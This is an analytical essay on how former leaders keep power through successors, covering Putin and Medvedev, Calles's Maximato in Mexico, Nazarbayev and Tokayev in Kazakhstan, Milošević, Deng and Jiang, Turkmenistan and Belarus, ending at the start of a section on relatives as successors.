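Shevtsova and Kramer think Putin chose Medvedev to hold the presidency until Putin could return, and made him prime minister as a reward for loyally doing so. Medvedev's liberal speeches made the government look better abroad but changed almost nothing in Russia.

Both men's statements at the congress support the view that the swap was an old plan. Putin said that they had reached an understanding years earlier about what each would do. Medvedev's account was weaker. TASS's *United RF congress unanimously approves election programme* (2011) quotes him as saying that they had discussed "this version of developments" when they formed their alliance, which implies that there were other versions. Both men also had a good reason to describe the swap as an old plan, because otherwise Medvedev would have looked as if he had just lost his job.

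World Politics Review objected that Putin didn't need such a complicated scheme. He could have amended the constitution in 2007, or had Medvedev resign after a year or two and taken over as acting president. It also argued that he wouldn't have needed a dual-key system if he had expected Medvedev to follow orders. The first argument is not very convincing, since a leader who wants to appear to respect the term limit has reason to wait out a full term. The second is also questionable, because anyone who hands a large legal power to a subordinate might want a second key in case the subordinate changes his mind.

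What people close to Medvedev say he wanted is better evidence against the placeholder view. Kudrin told the newspaper *Kommersant* in January 2012 that the announcement had completely surprised him. He recalled that Medvedev had made it clear at almost every meeting that he wanted another nomination, and Kudrin did not think he was pretending. Kudrin had fought with Medvedev over the budget, and Medvedev had just dismissed him, so he had little reason to improve Medvedev's reputation. But even a willing placeholder would have had reason to talk about a second term, to avoid becoming a lame duck.

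Sources for the newspaper *Vedomosti*, whose account Baturo and Mikhaylov summarise, believed that Medvedev and Putin settled on Putin's candidacy only in August 2011. Some of them thought Medvedev had meant to announce his own candidacy at a press conference that May. Just before it, Putin launched a new political movement, the All-Russia People's Front, and Medvedev did not announce a run. A journalist at the September congress remembered someone writing Medvedev's name by hand into a blank space at the top of the party list. Arkady Dvorkovich, one of Medvedev's closest aides, tweeted during the event that there was "nothing to be happy about." Several people who had openly backed a second term for Medvedev had already lost posts or come under official pressure.

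Baturo and Mikhaylov describe the tandem as a weak diarchy, meaning joint rule by two unequal leaders, in which the senior one decided to return to the presidency. Informed observers found this outcome hard to predict at the time. In February 2011, for example, Fortescue expected Putin to remain prime minister and let Medvedev have a second term as president.

Monaghan, writing in June 2011, thought that whether Putin or Medvedev would run was the wrong question, because little would change under either president. He saw around them a team of about ten or eleven senior officials and businessmen who wanted stability and broadly agreed on policy. Most had known both men for years. Some Russian analysts he cites went further and argued that this team would choose the candidate.

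The existence of a team helps explain several things, including the joint appointments, Medvedev's failure to build a following of his own, and why he seems so rarely to have tried. Vesnovskaya reports in *Russia* that he told supporters in October 2011 that he and Putin had never competed, and that he would not have become president without their alliance. But Kudrin, whom Monaghan includes in the inner group, says he learned of the decision when everyone else did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the team chose the candidate. The available evidence suggests that Putin and Medvedev settled the matter between themselves, and that Medvedev had much less to bargain with.

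Most likely, Medvedev hoped to stay, while Putin kept the ability to return and either decided late or told very few people. This fits much of what Shevtsova and Kramer say, because Medvedev could serve as a placeholder without agreeing to be one. Nobody outside Putin and Medvedev's circle can say whether Putin had already decided in 2007 to return. By 2011 it made little practical difference, because Medvedev had no party, few appointees and no public campaign with which to resist.

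### The price of the exchange

The swap worked, but it angered many people who had been willing to tolerate the tandem. Shevtsova and Kramer write that Russians saw it as "a slap in the face." On the day of the announcement, Gennady Gudkov, a Duma deputy from another party, warned that people were tired of the same names and that unrest would follow without reform. In the December Duma elections, United Russia's official share of the vote fell from 64 percent in 2007 to just under half. Shevtsova and Kramer cite exit polls that put its real share closer to 35 percent. Evidence of fraud brought very large crowds into the streets that month, and tens of thousands protested again in Moscow on the eve of Putin's inauguration.

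The swap can't account for all of this. United Russia had already slipped to about 40 percent in regional elections in March 2011, and in a Levada poll that July, 53 percent expected the Duma vote to be an imitation of an election. The fraud was the immediate cause of the protests. But because of the swap, voters knew who the next president would be more than five months before the presidential election, and some lost the hopes they had placed in Medvedev. A constitutional amendment in 2020 reset Putin's terms, so he did not have to repeat the exchange. The election law that followed allows him to run twice more and exempts Medvedev as well, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmakers adopt legislation on ‘zeroing out’ Putin’s presidential terms* (2021).

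## Ruling through a party and successive presidents: Calles in Mexico, 1928–1936

Plutarco Elías Calles, a general of the Mexican Revolution, completed his term as president on 1 December 1928 but remained the most powerful politician in Mexico until June 1935, while four presidents held office. His supporters called him the *Jefe Máximo* (supreme chief) of the Revolution, so the period is usually called the Maximato. Unlike Putin, who served as prime minister, Calles held no government post for most of this period. He relied on a party that he founded as he left the presidency.

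### A term limit loosened for Obregón

The Mexican Revolution began in 1910 as a revolt against a president who had held power for decades, and a ban on re-election was one of its main legacies. Álvaro Obregón, president from 1920 to 1924, still wanted to return to office. His followers pressed his successor, Calles, into accepting a constitutional amendment that allowed a former president to run again. Obregón won the 1928 election, but a religious fanatic assassinated him on 17 July, before he took office. According to Country Studies' *The Maximato*, Calles then decided to respect the ban on re-election and chose a supporter as interim president.

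*Historia de la Revolución mexicana, 1928-1934* (Meyer, Segovia and Lajous, 2022) suggests that Calles had little choice but to leave office. The US ambassador was among those who urged him to try to stay, but he needed another constitutional amendment and had too few followers of his own to get one. Many followers of the murdered Obregón suspected Calles of the killing. To calm them, he dropped one of his main allies, the labour leader Luis Morones, as industry minister and let an Obregón loyalist take over the police and the investigation.

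On 1 September 1928 Calles told Congress that Mexico had to stop being the country of one man and become a nation of institutions and laws. Four days later he met thirty of the leading generals and asked that no officer seek the presidency. They agreed and let him choose the interim president. Staying out of the race was easier for each general to accept because his rivals would not get the office either.

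### Party, army and correspondence

The National Revolutionary Party, founded in March 1929, began as a federation of local parties. These parties and their bosses kept their autonomy at first, so few had reason to fight it. But its statutes gave nearly all the important decisions to a national executive committee. The party's members of Congress had to join a bloc that answered to this committee, and politicians it expelled had almost nowhere else to go. Pozas writes in *El Maximato* that the party also enrolled government employees. In January 1930 the president had the finance ministry deduct a day's pay from these employees for the party in every month with 31 days.

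Calles chaired the organising committee for only a week. Morones used a union congress that Calles attended to attack the new president, and Calles resigned in the quarrel that followed, promising to live as "the most obscure citizen." Meyer and colleagues think he gained by resigning, because he could still intervene through the men who ran the party but no longer had to answer for what it did.

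Some of Obregón's generals rejected the arrangement and rebelled under Gonzalo Escobar on 3 March 1929, during the party's founding convention. The government had known of the plot for weeks, and Calles led the campaign that defeated the rebels within about three months. Their defeat removed many of the commanders who might have challenged him.

Officials also wrote to Calles constantly, and he kept their letters. In *El Maximato*, González Morfín (2022) used this private correspondence to see how far Calles's influence reached. Lázaro Cárdenas, then governor of Michoacán, told Calles's secretary in advance that he would be on a trip and out of reach of a telephone for about twelve days. The governor of Zacatecas wanted help getting a bank branch, and the Spanish ambassador wanted help selling coastguard ships to Mexico.

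In November 1933, students in Guadalajara were protesting against socialist education. The governor of Jalisco reported to Calles, although the interior ministry was the proper authority. Calles answered that he feared workers and peasants might themselves punish the students. The governor took the hint and replied that workers' and peasants' groups had organised against the protesters that morning.

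An archive like this somewhat exaggerates Calles's importance, because it contains what people sent to him and not what they sent to the president. Many requests also failed. After a cyclone hit Tampico in 1933, Calles wrote to the local commander that the president had already ordered relief. González Morfín concludes that Calles was behind the relief effort, but the letter is equally consistent with the president having acted on his own. The archive is better evidence of whom officials thought they had to please. If Hale is right that people obey a leader they expect to be able to punish them later, officials' belief that they had to please Calles was itself a large part of his power.

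### Emilio Portes Gil, 1928–1930

Portes Gil, a civilian and former governor of Tamaulipas, was acceptable to both Obregón's supporters and Calles's. He had supported Obregón and clashed with Morones, but he had also kept visiting Calles after the assassination, when most politicians stayed away. Congress elected him by 277 votes to none. The two deputies who abstained had planned to vote for him until they learned that he was also Calles's choice.

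José Manuel Puig Casauranc, an associate of Calles, described the intended division of labour as a "duality" in which the president would run the administration and Calles would manage the politicians through the party. As president, Portes Gil distributed almost two million hectares of land to more than 126,000 peasants in a single year, even though Calles wanted to slow land reform. He gave the National University its autonomy and reached the agreement of June 1929 that reopened the churches after three years of conflict. He also greatly weakened Morones's labour confederation, which had been an important source of support for Calles.

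### Pascual Ortiz Rubio, 1930–1932

Aarón Sáenz, who had run Obregón's campaign, was the favourite to follow Portes Gil. Calles appeared to accept him. In November 1928 Calles persuaded the other leading politicians to promise to stay in their posts until the 21st, past the date by which the constitution required candidates to resign. This kept Sáenz's strongest potential rivals out of the race, but it also left Calles without a prominent alternative if he wanted one.

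Ortiz Rubio, the alternative to Sáenz, arrived from Brazil in December. He had lived abroad as a diplomat since 1923 and had no following in Mexico. Most of the 950 delegates at the party's convention had probably come to vote for Sáenz, but they changed sides when they saw Calles's closest associates backing Ortiz Rubio, though Calles himself said nothing in public. Sáenz called the convention a farce and withdrew, but he didn't rebel, and he later received cabinet posts.

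Calles could pick such a weak successor because the party could win an election for a man with no supporters. It did so in November 1929, using fraud and violence against the opposition candidate, the writer José Vasconcelos.

Ortiz Rubio agreed on his cabinet with Calles at a meeting in New York. Only the private secretary was really Ortiz Rubio's man, and the interior ministry went to Portes Gil, by then his chief enemy. On the day of his inauguration, 5 February 1930, a gunman shot him in the face. He survived, and six days later he tried to take over the party by putting an ally, Basilio Vadillo, in charge. Congressional elections were due in July, and whoever controlled the party would choose most of the next Congress.

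Portes Gil worked against Vadillo from the interior ministry. Calles then turned on Vadillo too, and Vadillo resigned on 22 April. Portes Gil took over his post and used it to keep President Ortiz Rubio's supporters out of Congress. About 150 men who thought they had won seats, many of them Ortiz Rubio's allies, lost them in the party's review of the results. This made Portes Gil too strong for Calles's liking. Calles attacked him in a speech on 4 October, and Portes Gil lost the post three days later.

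Cárdenas, the next head of the party, told its members to support the president, with little effect. In 1931 Congress refused even to let Ortiz Rubio deliver his annual report in a stadium, though the party leadership backed the request. Cárdenas resigned that August. In October the war minister, Joaquín Amaro, who had resisted Calles's influence, had to leave, and Calles took the ministry himself.

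Calles handed the war ministry to Abelardo Rodríguez in the summer of 1932, then declared that he opposed any of his friends joining the cabinet. As Pozas explains, this made it impossible for Ortiz Rubio to keep a government together, and he resigned in September. Calles had no legal power to remove a president, but he could force one to resign by making sure that nobody important would join the government.

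Ortiz Rubio enacted the Federal Labour Law and shifted spending towards irrigation, farm credit and social programmes. But he lost nearly every fight over appointments.

### Abelardo Rodríguez, 1932–1934

Rodríguez, who served out the rest of the term, was one of Calles's most loyal followers, but he protected his position better than Ortiz Rubio had. Early on he sent his ministers a circular reminding them that, under the constitution, only the president could appoint and dismiss them, and he alone was responsible for the government's acts. Pozas writes that Rodríguez also became the only go-between for Calles and the country's political groups. Politicians therefore had to bring their business to him first, and he often settled it himself. The finance minister, Alberto Pani, did not realize this had changed until he had to resign.

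In March 1933, during this presidency, Mexico restored the ban on re-election for presidents and governors, and required members of Congress to sit out a term before returning. Pozas thinks the change strengthened Calles, because local bosses could no longer keep the same seats indefinitely and the party had more nominations to hand out. But it also closed Calles's own legal way back to the presidency, which the amendment made for Obregón had presumably left open.

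### Were the presidents puppets?

Country Studies presents the older view that Calles ruled through three presidents who were essentially his puppets. There is good evidence for this, since Calles had the decisive say in choosing all three, forced one of them out, and controlled the party throughout. According to Country Studies, he also ordered a near halt to land reform under Rodríguez.

In *The Maximato*, Mendieta Ramírez (2013) argues instead for a "moderate Maximato," in which Calles and the sitting president shared power and limited each other. To test this, Mendieta Ramírez classified the members of each cabinet from 1916 to 1935 by political affiliation, profession and government experience. Supporters of Calles made up 62.5 percent of the cabinet under Portes Gil, 40 percent under Ortiz Rubio and almost half under Rodríguez.

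These figures are weak evidence. Affiliation is hard to code, and some of the coding looks wrong. The study reports that 71.4 percent of Venustiano Carranza's cabinet called themselves supporters of Calles, when Calles was only just getting his first important post in government. Cabinets were also small. Ortiz Rubio started with nine department heads and a private secretary, so reclassifying two people would change the share by twenty points.

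Even accurate figures for the share of ministers from Calles's circle would not measure his control. That share was lowest under Ortiz Rubio, the president Calles treated worst. A minister from outside the circle could still owe Calles his job, and controlling the interior and war ministries mattered more than having a cabinet majority. Mendieta Ramírez also points out that Ortiz Rubio refused when Calles asked him to leave politics to the party. This is a reasonable objection to calling Ortiz Rubio a puppet, though refusing did not help him.

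The evidence that Calles shared power with the president is much stronger for Rodríguez. Land reform went faster under him than under Ortiz Rubio, though not as fast as under Portes Gil, so it is hard to argue that reform nearly stopped. He introduced a minimum wage and the first Agrarian Code, and he completed his term. He also seems to have aligned himself more with Cárdenas as Cárdenas gained strength, and to have replaced some of Calles's supporters with Cárdenas's. Calles dominated nominations and could bring down a president who fought him over them, but presidents who avoided that fight had considerable freedom in running the government.

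### How Cárdenas removed Calles

By 1933 the Depression had brought strikes and rural unrest, and the left wing of the party wanted Cárdenas as the next president. Calles agreed in order to avoid a split. He had reason to think he could manage Cárdenas, who had followed him for years. But he no longer controlled the whole party. At the convention that nominated Cárdenas, delegates voted for stronger land reform and for socialist education against the wishes of Calles's circle, as Medin recounts in *Cárdenas. Del maximato al presidencialismo*.

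Cárdenas took office on 1 December 1934 with several of Calles's allies in his cabinet, including Calles's son Rodolfo. He did not challenge them at first. He quietly made changes among the army's senior commanders, defended striking workers, and toured the country. He also opened a telegraph line for citizens to send him complaints.

The open clash began on 12 June 1935, when the newspapers printed an interview Calles had given to a group of friendly senators. He condemned the strikes and warned that the party was dividing into his supporters and the president's, as it had under Ortiz Rubio. Most of the party's members of Congress congratulated him. González Morfín finds that prominent politicians had stopped sending Calles private messages of support at the start of 1935, but the public congratulations suggest that many still expected him to win.

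Cárdenas answered on 14 June, defending the strikes and stressing that he was speaking as constitutional president. Unions and the main peasant confederation backed him, and the army stayed loyal. He then made his whole cabinet resign, and by 17 June he had a new one without Calles's supporters.

Portes Gil returned to run the party and removed Calles's followers from the party, Congress and the governorships, much as he had once removed Ortiz Rubio's. Cárdenas later replaced Portes Gil too, after complaints that he was using the party for himself. The new war minister, Andrés Figueroa, took important posts away from officers close to Calles. By September, members of Congress who had applauded Calles in June were denouncing the Maximato.

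Calles went abroad for some months and came back on 13 December 1935 to defend his record. More than fifty messages of support from that year survive in his files, but none came from anyone of political importance. On 10 April 1936 Cárdenas expelled him from the country by decree, together with Morones and two other allies.

Cárdenas prevailed over Calles mainly by using the president's powers to dismiss ministers and assign army commands. Ortiz Rubio had the same powers, but Calles's boycott worked against him because politicians expected Calles to win, whereas Cárdenas had other people ready to fill the posts. Cárdenas had also used the government's influence over strikes and land to build support that did not depend on the party. In June 1935 he had more than five years left in office, and Calles could never legally return to the presidency, so ambitious officials had good reason to side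 with Cárdenas.

Medin concludes that Cárdenas reversed the relationship between party and president, so that the president now directed the party. Mexican presidents after 1940 still chose their successors but lost their power when they left office.

### The "Maximato" charge against López Obrador

Mexicans still use the word Maximato for a former president's rule through a successor. In recent years critics have applied it to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, president from 2018 to 2024, and Claudia Sheinbaum, his chosen successor. López Obrador founded the ruling party, Morena. His son became its organisation secretary in 2024, and several of López Obrador's ministers stayed on under Sheinbaum. These ties give him ways to influence her government, but they don't show that he directs it. The evidence against Calles goes further, because he replaced party leaders whom the president wanted to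 keep, and governors asked him for instructions.

On 2 September 2026 Sheinbaum denied both that López Obrador governs alongside her and that they have fallen out (Gandara, *Ni AMLO cogobierna conmigo, ni hay ruptura, dice Sheinbaum*, 2026). Cuarto Poder's *AMLO ha sido respetuoso de nuestro gobierno* quotes her as saying that he had not made a single call to tell her what to do. She called the idea that he governs from behind her very *machista* because it assumes that a woman cannot run a government. Her denial is weak evidence, because a president who did take orders would also deny it.

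Her popularity is somewhat better evidence. An Enkoll poll around the time of her denial put her approval at 69 percent, so she probably depends on López Obrador far less than Ortiz Rubio depended on Calles. López Obrador also can't run for president again, so officials have less reason to fear him in the long run.

*Cruje el Maximato* (Zaid, 2026) argued in late September that López Obrador had founded a Maximato, but that his leadership was declining and his differences with Sheinbaum were growing. López Obrador had returned to public view by early October, amid disputes inside the governing camp, according to Los Ángeles Press' *México* (2026). Sheinbaum welcomed his return. On 1 December she still credited eight years of results to their shared political project, according to Grande's *Sheinbaum presume 30 logros de la 4T a 8 años con Morena* (2026). Neither gesture suggests an open break,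 but a president who makes her own decisions could easily have made both.

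## Ruling from a security council, army post or honorary title

Calles held no government post for most of the Maximato, and Cárdenas broke his hold on Mexico by dismissing his allies. Some later leaders tried to avoid that weakness by keeping or creating a second post that had its own legal powers and wasn't subject to the presidential term limit. The law then requires the successor to share power, so he has to overcome both the law and his patron to govern alone.

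A term limit forced Slobodan Milošević out of the Serbian presidency in 1997, but Nursultan Nazarbayev in Kazakhstan and Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow in Turkmenistan faced no such limit and chose when to leave.

### How Nazarbayev prepared to leave

Nazarbayev had led Kazakhstan since 1990. The constitution allowed other presidents two consecutive terms, but a law on the country's first president exempted him (Interfax, 2023). When he resigned in March 2019, aged 78, he could legally have kept running for re-election indefinitely.

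He had prepared for about two years. A constitutional reform in 2017 moved some of the president's powers to parliament and the government. On 5 July 2018 he signed a law that gave him "the lifelong right to lead the Security Council as its chairman," according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh President given right to head National Security Council for life*.

Until then the council had been an obscure advisory body. Under the law (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2018), the council's decisions bind every state agency and official. Members vote by simple majority, but no decision takes effect until the chairman approves it, and the chairman's own decisions are also binding. According to an analysis of the bill archived by the UN refugee agency UNHCR, the council would have twelve members, including the president, the prime minister and the head of the National Security Committee (KNB), the domestic intelligence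 service. A new president would therefore be one of the twelve members, with Nazarbayev as chairman.

Nazarbayev also stayed on as chairman of the ruling party, Nur Otan. The president needed parliament's consent to appoint a prime minister, so chairing the party gave Nazarbayev a say in who ran the government. He also held the title of *Elbasy*, or leader of the nation, which carried legal privileges. The law on the first president gave him immunity from prosecution and the right to put proposals to officials, and it required the government to agree its domestic and foreign policy with him.

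*Kazakhstan is Ahead of Russia*, published by Riddle Russia soon after Nazarbayev resigned, argued that he wanted a "collective successor," with power divided among several posts so that no single clan could take everything after he was gone. It predicted that the rules would work as long as he controlled the process in one way or another, and raised doubts only about what would come later. This was too optimistic, since the rules broke down while he still chaired the Security Council.

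### Two centres of authority

The presidency passed to the speaker of the Senate, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, a career diplomat and former prime minister, who then won an election in June 2019. Umarov (2026), in *Where Are President Tokayev’s Political Reforms Leading Kazakhstan?*, thinks Nazarbayev deliberately picked a rather elderly man who would have little time to build a personal regime. But Tokayev had long experience of running the state, and foreign governments knew him.

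On 9 October 2019 Tokayev signed a decree that obliged him to consult Nazarbayev, the chairman of the Security Council, before making most senior appointments. The public learned of it twelve days later. Lillis (2019), in *Kazakhstan*, describes this as an effective veto for Nazarbayev. The requirement covered most ministers, the regional governors, the central bank, the prosecutor-general, the KNB and the head of Tokayev's bodyguard. Tokayev could choose only the ministers of defence, the interior and foreign affairs without consulting him.

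This exception was narrower than it looks, because the decree also covered the chief of the general staff, the heads of the branches of the armed forces, the regional army commanders and the commander of the National Guard. Tokayev could pick his own defence minister, but not the officers who led the troops. A successor can usually replace his patron's appointees over time, and the decree gave Nazarbayev a legal way to slow this down.

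Observers disagreed about what the decree meant. Lillis suggests that Nazarbayev's circle was trying to rein in Tokayev, who had recently criticised the state of the capital and pressed for a corruption investigation into its light railway. The justice minister said the decree only put the 2018 law into practice. Both explanations could be true. Nazarbayev told state television that there was no "duopoly" and that he gave advice when asked.

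Although the rule was public, Nazarbayev's conversations with Tokayev were private. Silvan (2022), in *Leadership successions in Central Asia*, concludes that no one can tell how much power Nazarbayev exercised in these years. Nazarbayev was also giving up some of his power. In April 2021 he handed Tokayev the chair of the Assembly of the People of Kazakhstan, a consultative body for the country's ethnic groups (Interfax, *Nazarbayev's chairmanship in Kazakh Security Council, Assembly of People of Kazakhstan*). That November he announced that he would hand over the party leadership as well.

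### January 2022

Protests over fuel prices began in the western oil town of Zhanaozen on 2 January 2022 and spread across Kazakhstan within days. In Almaty, the largest city, they turned into riots and shooting, and more than 200 people died nationwide. Protesters shouted "get out, old man," meaning Nazarbayev.

On 5 January Tokayev announced that he now chaired the Security Council. He asked the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, to send troops. He also dismissed the head of the KNB, Karim Masimov, a close ally of Nazarbayev. A court later sentenced Masimov to eighteen years in prison for treason and attempting a coup.

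The law still reserved the chair for Nazarbayev for life, and parliament did not change it until the following month, but officials treated Tokayev as chairman from that day on. Nazarbayev's spokesman said Nazarbayev had given up the post voluntarily, which outsiders can't verify. The change also ended Nazarbayev's veto over appointments, because the decree had given him that power as chairman of the council.

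Hale's account of how officials choose sides fits these events well. Nazarbayev was 81 and did not appear in public for almost two weeks. He had the legal right to run for president again, but few people can have expected him to. The arrival of Russian troops made it clear that Moscow supported Tokayev. Officials who wondered which man would be able to punish them in a year's time could easily choose Tokayev.

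Kazakhstan's experience suggests that two centres of authority can coexist while officials are able to satisfy both, but that a crisis may force officials to choose between them. *Kazakh lessons for authoritarian leaders*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues more broadly that authoritarian systems do not accept dual power and one ruler must eventually defeat the other. This goes too far, since Putin and Medvedev shared power for four years and parted without a fight.

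### How Tokayev removed Nazarbayev's privileges

Tokayev took over the party on 28 January 2022. On 7 February he signed amendments that made the president the chairman of the Security Council by law and let him choose its members. The amendments also ended the government's duty to agree policy with Nazarbayev, according to TRT World's *Kazakh President Tokayev strips predecessor Nazarbayev of key powers* (2022). The amended text, published by the Republic of Kazakhstan (2022), still let Nazarbayev address parliament, speak at government meetings on important questions and sit on the Constitutional Council, but he could no longer decide anything alone.

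Nazarbayev kept his honours as first president for longer. In a referendum on 5 June 2022, voters approved a package of amendments that removed the first president's status from the constitution. The new Constitutional Court then ruled that the law on the first president no longer had a legal basis, as The Astana Times' *Constitutional Court in Kazakhstan Rules in First Decision* reports. Parliament voted to repeal the law in January 2023, and Tokayev signed the repeal in February. According to RFE/RL, the repeal ended legal immunity for his predecessor's immediate family, state money and bodyguards, and the former president's right to address the nation.

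Sorbello (2023), in *The Week in Kazakhstan*, noted that the constitution still protected Nazarbayev himself from prosecution. Umarov writes that Nazarbayev has since lost that immunity too. But he still lives in Kazakhstan, and in July 2026 the country's main mosque was named after him. Umarov thinks Tokayev is using such gestures to hint to his own successor how to treat a former president.

### The constitution of 2026 and Tokayev's options

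Tokayev now faces the same decision. Kazakhstan adopted a new constitution by referendum on 15 March 2026, with 87 percent in favour by the official count. It took effect on 1 July and allows a president one seven-year term. In July the Constitutional Court ruled that terms under the old constitution do not count, so Tokayev may run again, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan’s Constitutional Court says Tokayev can run for another term* (2026). He has said he will leave when his term ends in 2029. OSW's *Kazakhstan’s new constitution* (2026) predicts that he will seek some influence after that, though not the full control that Nazarbayev wanted.

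The constitution created a People's Council and a vice-presidency, either of which Tokayev might use to keep power after leaving the presidency. The president appoints the council's members, but it can only advise. Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026) mentions the possibility of Tokayev stepping down early, installing a successor as president and becoming vice-president himself.

As vice-president, Tokayev would be in a much weaker position than Nazarbayev was in 2019. The president appoints the vice-president with parliament's consent and decides what the vice-president does, according to Время's *Токаев подписал законы о вице-президенте, курултае и Халық Кеңесі* (2026), so Tokayev would depend on the person he had just promoted. But he would be first in line if the new president resigned or died, which could be very useful if the successor had agreed to resign on request.

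Tokayev appointed Erlan Karin, a close adviser, as vice-president on 31 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Kazakhstan appoints vice president* (2026). In March, OSW had named Karin as the most likely choice and thought Tokayev might be preparing the future vice-president to succeed him. Umarov, who is more cautious, thinks Nazarbayev lost control because he settled the succession too early and in too much detail, and that Tokayev wants the elite to believe for as long as possible that every option is open.

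### Milošević moves to the federal presidency

Serbia's 1990 constitution limited a president to two terms, and Milošević's second was ending in 1997. In July of that year, the federal parliament elected him president of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

Before Milošević became federal president, the office had carried little weight. Parliament had dismissed one president, the novelist Dobrica Ćosić, in 1993 with the votes of Milošević's party, and most observers considered the next, Zoran Lilić, a figurehead. By law the federal president commanded the army, subject to a Supreme Defence Council that also included the presidents of Serbia and Montenegro. But Serbia's large and heavily armed police force answered to the Serbian government, so Milošević still needed a reliable ally in his former office, the Serbian presidency.

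Milošević almost failed to get an ally elected president of Serbia. In October 1997 the ultranationalist Vojislav Šešelj narrowly beat Milošević's candidate, Lilić, in the run-off. The result was void only because turnout was below 50%. Another ally, Milan Milutinović, won the repeat election in December.

After that, Milošević ruled much as before. In autumn 1998 he removed the chief of the army's general staff and Jovica Stanišić, the head of Serbian state security. Stanišić's service belonged to Serbia, not the federation, so Milošević's power over it must have come from his party and his allies in the Serbian government.

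Milošević's new post also had a term limit, of one four-year term. In July 2000 his supporters in parliament changed the constitution to let him run again, this time in a direct election. He called the vote early and lost to Vojislav Koštunica in September. On 5 October huge crowds filled Belgrade, and neither the army nor the police would suppress them. Milošević conceded the next day.

### Deng, Jiang and the Central Military Commission

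China's constitution limited the state president to two consecutive terms until 2018, so Jiang Zemin had to hand that post to Hu Jintao in March 2003. The limit took little power from him, because the presidency is mostly ceremonial. China's real leader is usually the general secretary of the Communist Party, a post with no written term limit. Jiang had already passed that post to Hu in November 2002 under the party's informal retirement rules. He kept a third post, chairman of the party's Central Military Commission, which commands the army. That post had no term limit either, and he held it until September 2004.

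Jiang was following the example of Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful politician in the 1980s. Deng was never head of state or general secretary, so no term limit applied to him. He chaired the Central Military Commission from 1981. When he left the party's top committee in 1987, a party congress changed the rules to let him stay on as chairman. The other leaders also secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him. He helped remove two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, and in 1989 the army cleared Tiananmen Square with his approval.

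But Deng's authority did not depend on the chair. He gave up the chair in November 1989, and in early 1992, with no official post, he toured southern China and pushed the leadership back towards market reforms. He was a veteran of the revolution who had known many senior commanders for decades. Jiang had no military career and probably needed the formal post more.

Jiang benefited from his extra time chiefly through the officers he had promoted. Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, whom many observers regarded as Jiang's men, became vice-chairmen of the commission in 2002 and 2004 respectively. Both stayed until 2012 and reputedly limited Hu's control of the army throughout his chairmanship. Hu gave up the party leadership and the commission chairmanship together when he retired in 2012.

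### Turkmenistan's People's Council

Berdimuhamedow, Turkmenistan's president from 2007, faced no term limit. In February 2022 he announced an early election, and his son Serdar won it in March. According to The Times of Central Asia's *The Tradition of Power* (2026), the father then became chair of the People's Council, the Halk Maslahaty, and kept the title of National Leader of the Turkmen People.

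The council was then the upper house of parliament. In January 2023 Turkmenistan changed its constitution to remove the council from parliament, place it above the other representative bodies and give it authority to amend the constitution. On paper, the elder Berdimuhamedow is better protected than Nazarbayev was, because the younger Berdimuhamedow can't just ask parliament to take the powers back.

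The council's history is less reassuring, because Turkmenistan had an earlier People's Council with similar standing, whose members approved a new constitution in 2008 that abolished it. President Berdimuhamedow wanted the change, barely two years after his predecessor's death. His son Serdar is commander-in-chief and could in principle have the current council abolished too.

Silvan thought in 2022 that father and son might rule in tandem for years. Berdimuhamedow has continued to meet foreign leaders and supervise officials in public. No open dispute with Serdar has tested the council's powers, so it is hard to say how much of his influence comes from the post and how much from having a son as president.

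### What gives a post real command

Nazarbayev's lifelong right to chair Kazakhstan's Security Council gave him almost no protection, because it rested on an ordinary law that a president with a cooperative parliament could change in weeks. A post is safer when the people who can abolish it answer to the former leader rather than the successor. In China, for example, the Central Committee, which chose the chairman of the military commission, was full of people who had risen under Jiang.

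Power over appointments varies just as much. Nazarbayev could block Tokayev's candidates but could not appoint anyone himself, and his veto did not stop Tokayev from dismissing Masimov. Jiang could promote officers directly, so he still had allies in the army after he retired.

Armed units matter most in a crisis. The chairman of China's military commission gives orders to the army through its normal chain of command. Kazakhstan's Security Council coordinated the armed agencies, but the president remained commander-in-chief. In January 2022, a general who obeyed Tokayev was therefore following the constitution, whoever chaired the council. An officer who sided with Nazarbayev would have found that much harder to justify.

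These legal differences only partly determine how much power a patron keeps. Milošević made a weak post powerful by moving into it, and Deng kept much of his power with no post. Both had followers who expected them to stay in charge. A patron without that authority has to rely much more on his legal powers.

### Belarus: designing a post with Kazakhstan in view

Alexander Lukashenko, president of Belarus since 1994, has had no effective term limit since a 2004 referendum abolished it. After mass protests in 2020, he began creating a post he might retire to through the All-Belarusian People's Assembly, a gathering of loyal delegates that had met every few years since 1996 without any constitutional role. ECFR describes Kazakhstan's handover as the model that attracted him, though this is an inference from the similarity of the plans.

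A referendum in February 2022 added the assembly to the constitution. It has up to 1,200 delegates and can remove the president for treason or serious breaches of the constitution. It also elects the judges of the highest courts and the members of the election commission, approves military doctrine, and can declare martial law if the president fails to act. Its chairman therefore has much stronger legal powers against a disobedient successor than Nazarbayev had. The same referendum restored a limit of two presidential terms but started the count at the next election, so Lukashenko could stay until 2035.

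ECFR's commentary, written after the unrest in Kazakhstan but before the referendum, predicted that Lukashenko might take both posts himself. The delegates elected him chairman in April 2024, while he was still president, and he took another presidential term in January 2025. As long as he holds both posts, officials have no second centre of authority to defect to.

Lukashenko will find it harder to keep power if he gives up the presidency and keeps only the assembly. His successor would command the army and the police, and the assembly has no troops of its own. Lukashenko would need the delegates' votes to remove the new president, but many of them are ministers, judges and local officials whose careers would by then depend on that president.

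## Spouses, children and siblings in the leader's place

Nazarbayev and Lukashenko created posts for themselves to restrain a successor who turned disloyal. Leaders can also seek a successor who is less likely to turn on them, and many have looked within their own families.

### Why a relative looks safer

A leader's wife or son usually lives off the same fortune as the leader. A relative who becomes president and sends prosecutors after that fortune risks losing their own money, and perhaps their own freedom. The relative would also find it hard to change sides, because the family's enemies have little reason to trust one of its members. Versteeg and colleagues therefore describe choosing a relative as a possible way to avoid a disloyal successor.

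The family name can also win votes. *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* (Querubin 2013) summarises earlier work from the Philippines, which found that people who narrowly won their first race were four times as likely to have relatives in office later as people who narrowly lost. Narrow winners and losers should have about the same wealth and talent, so holding office itself seems to help the relatives.

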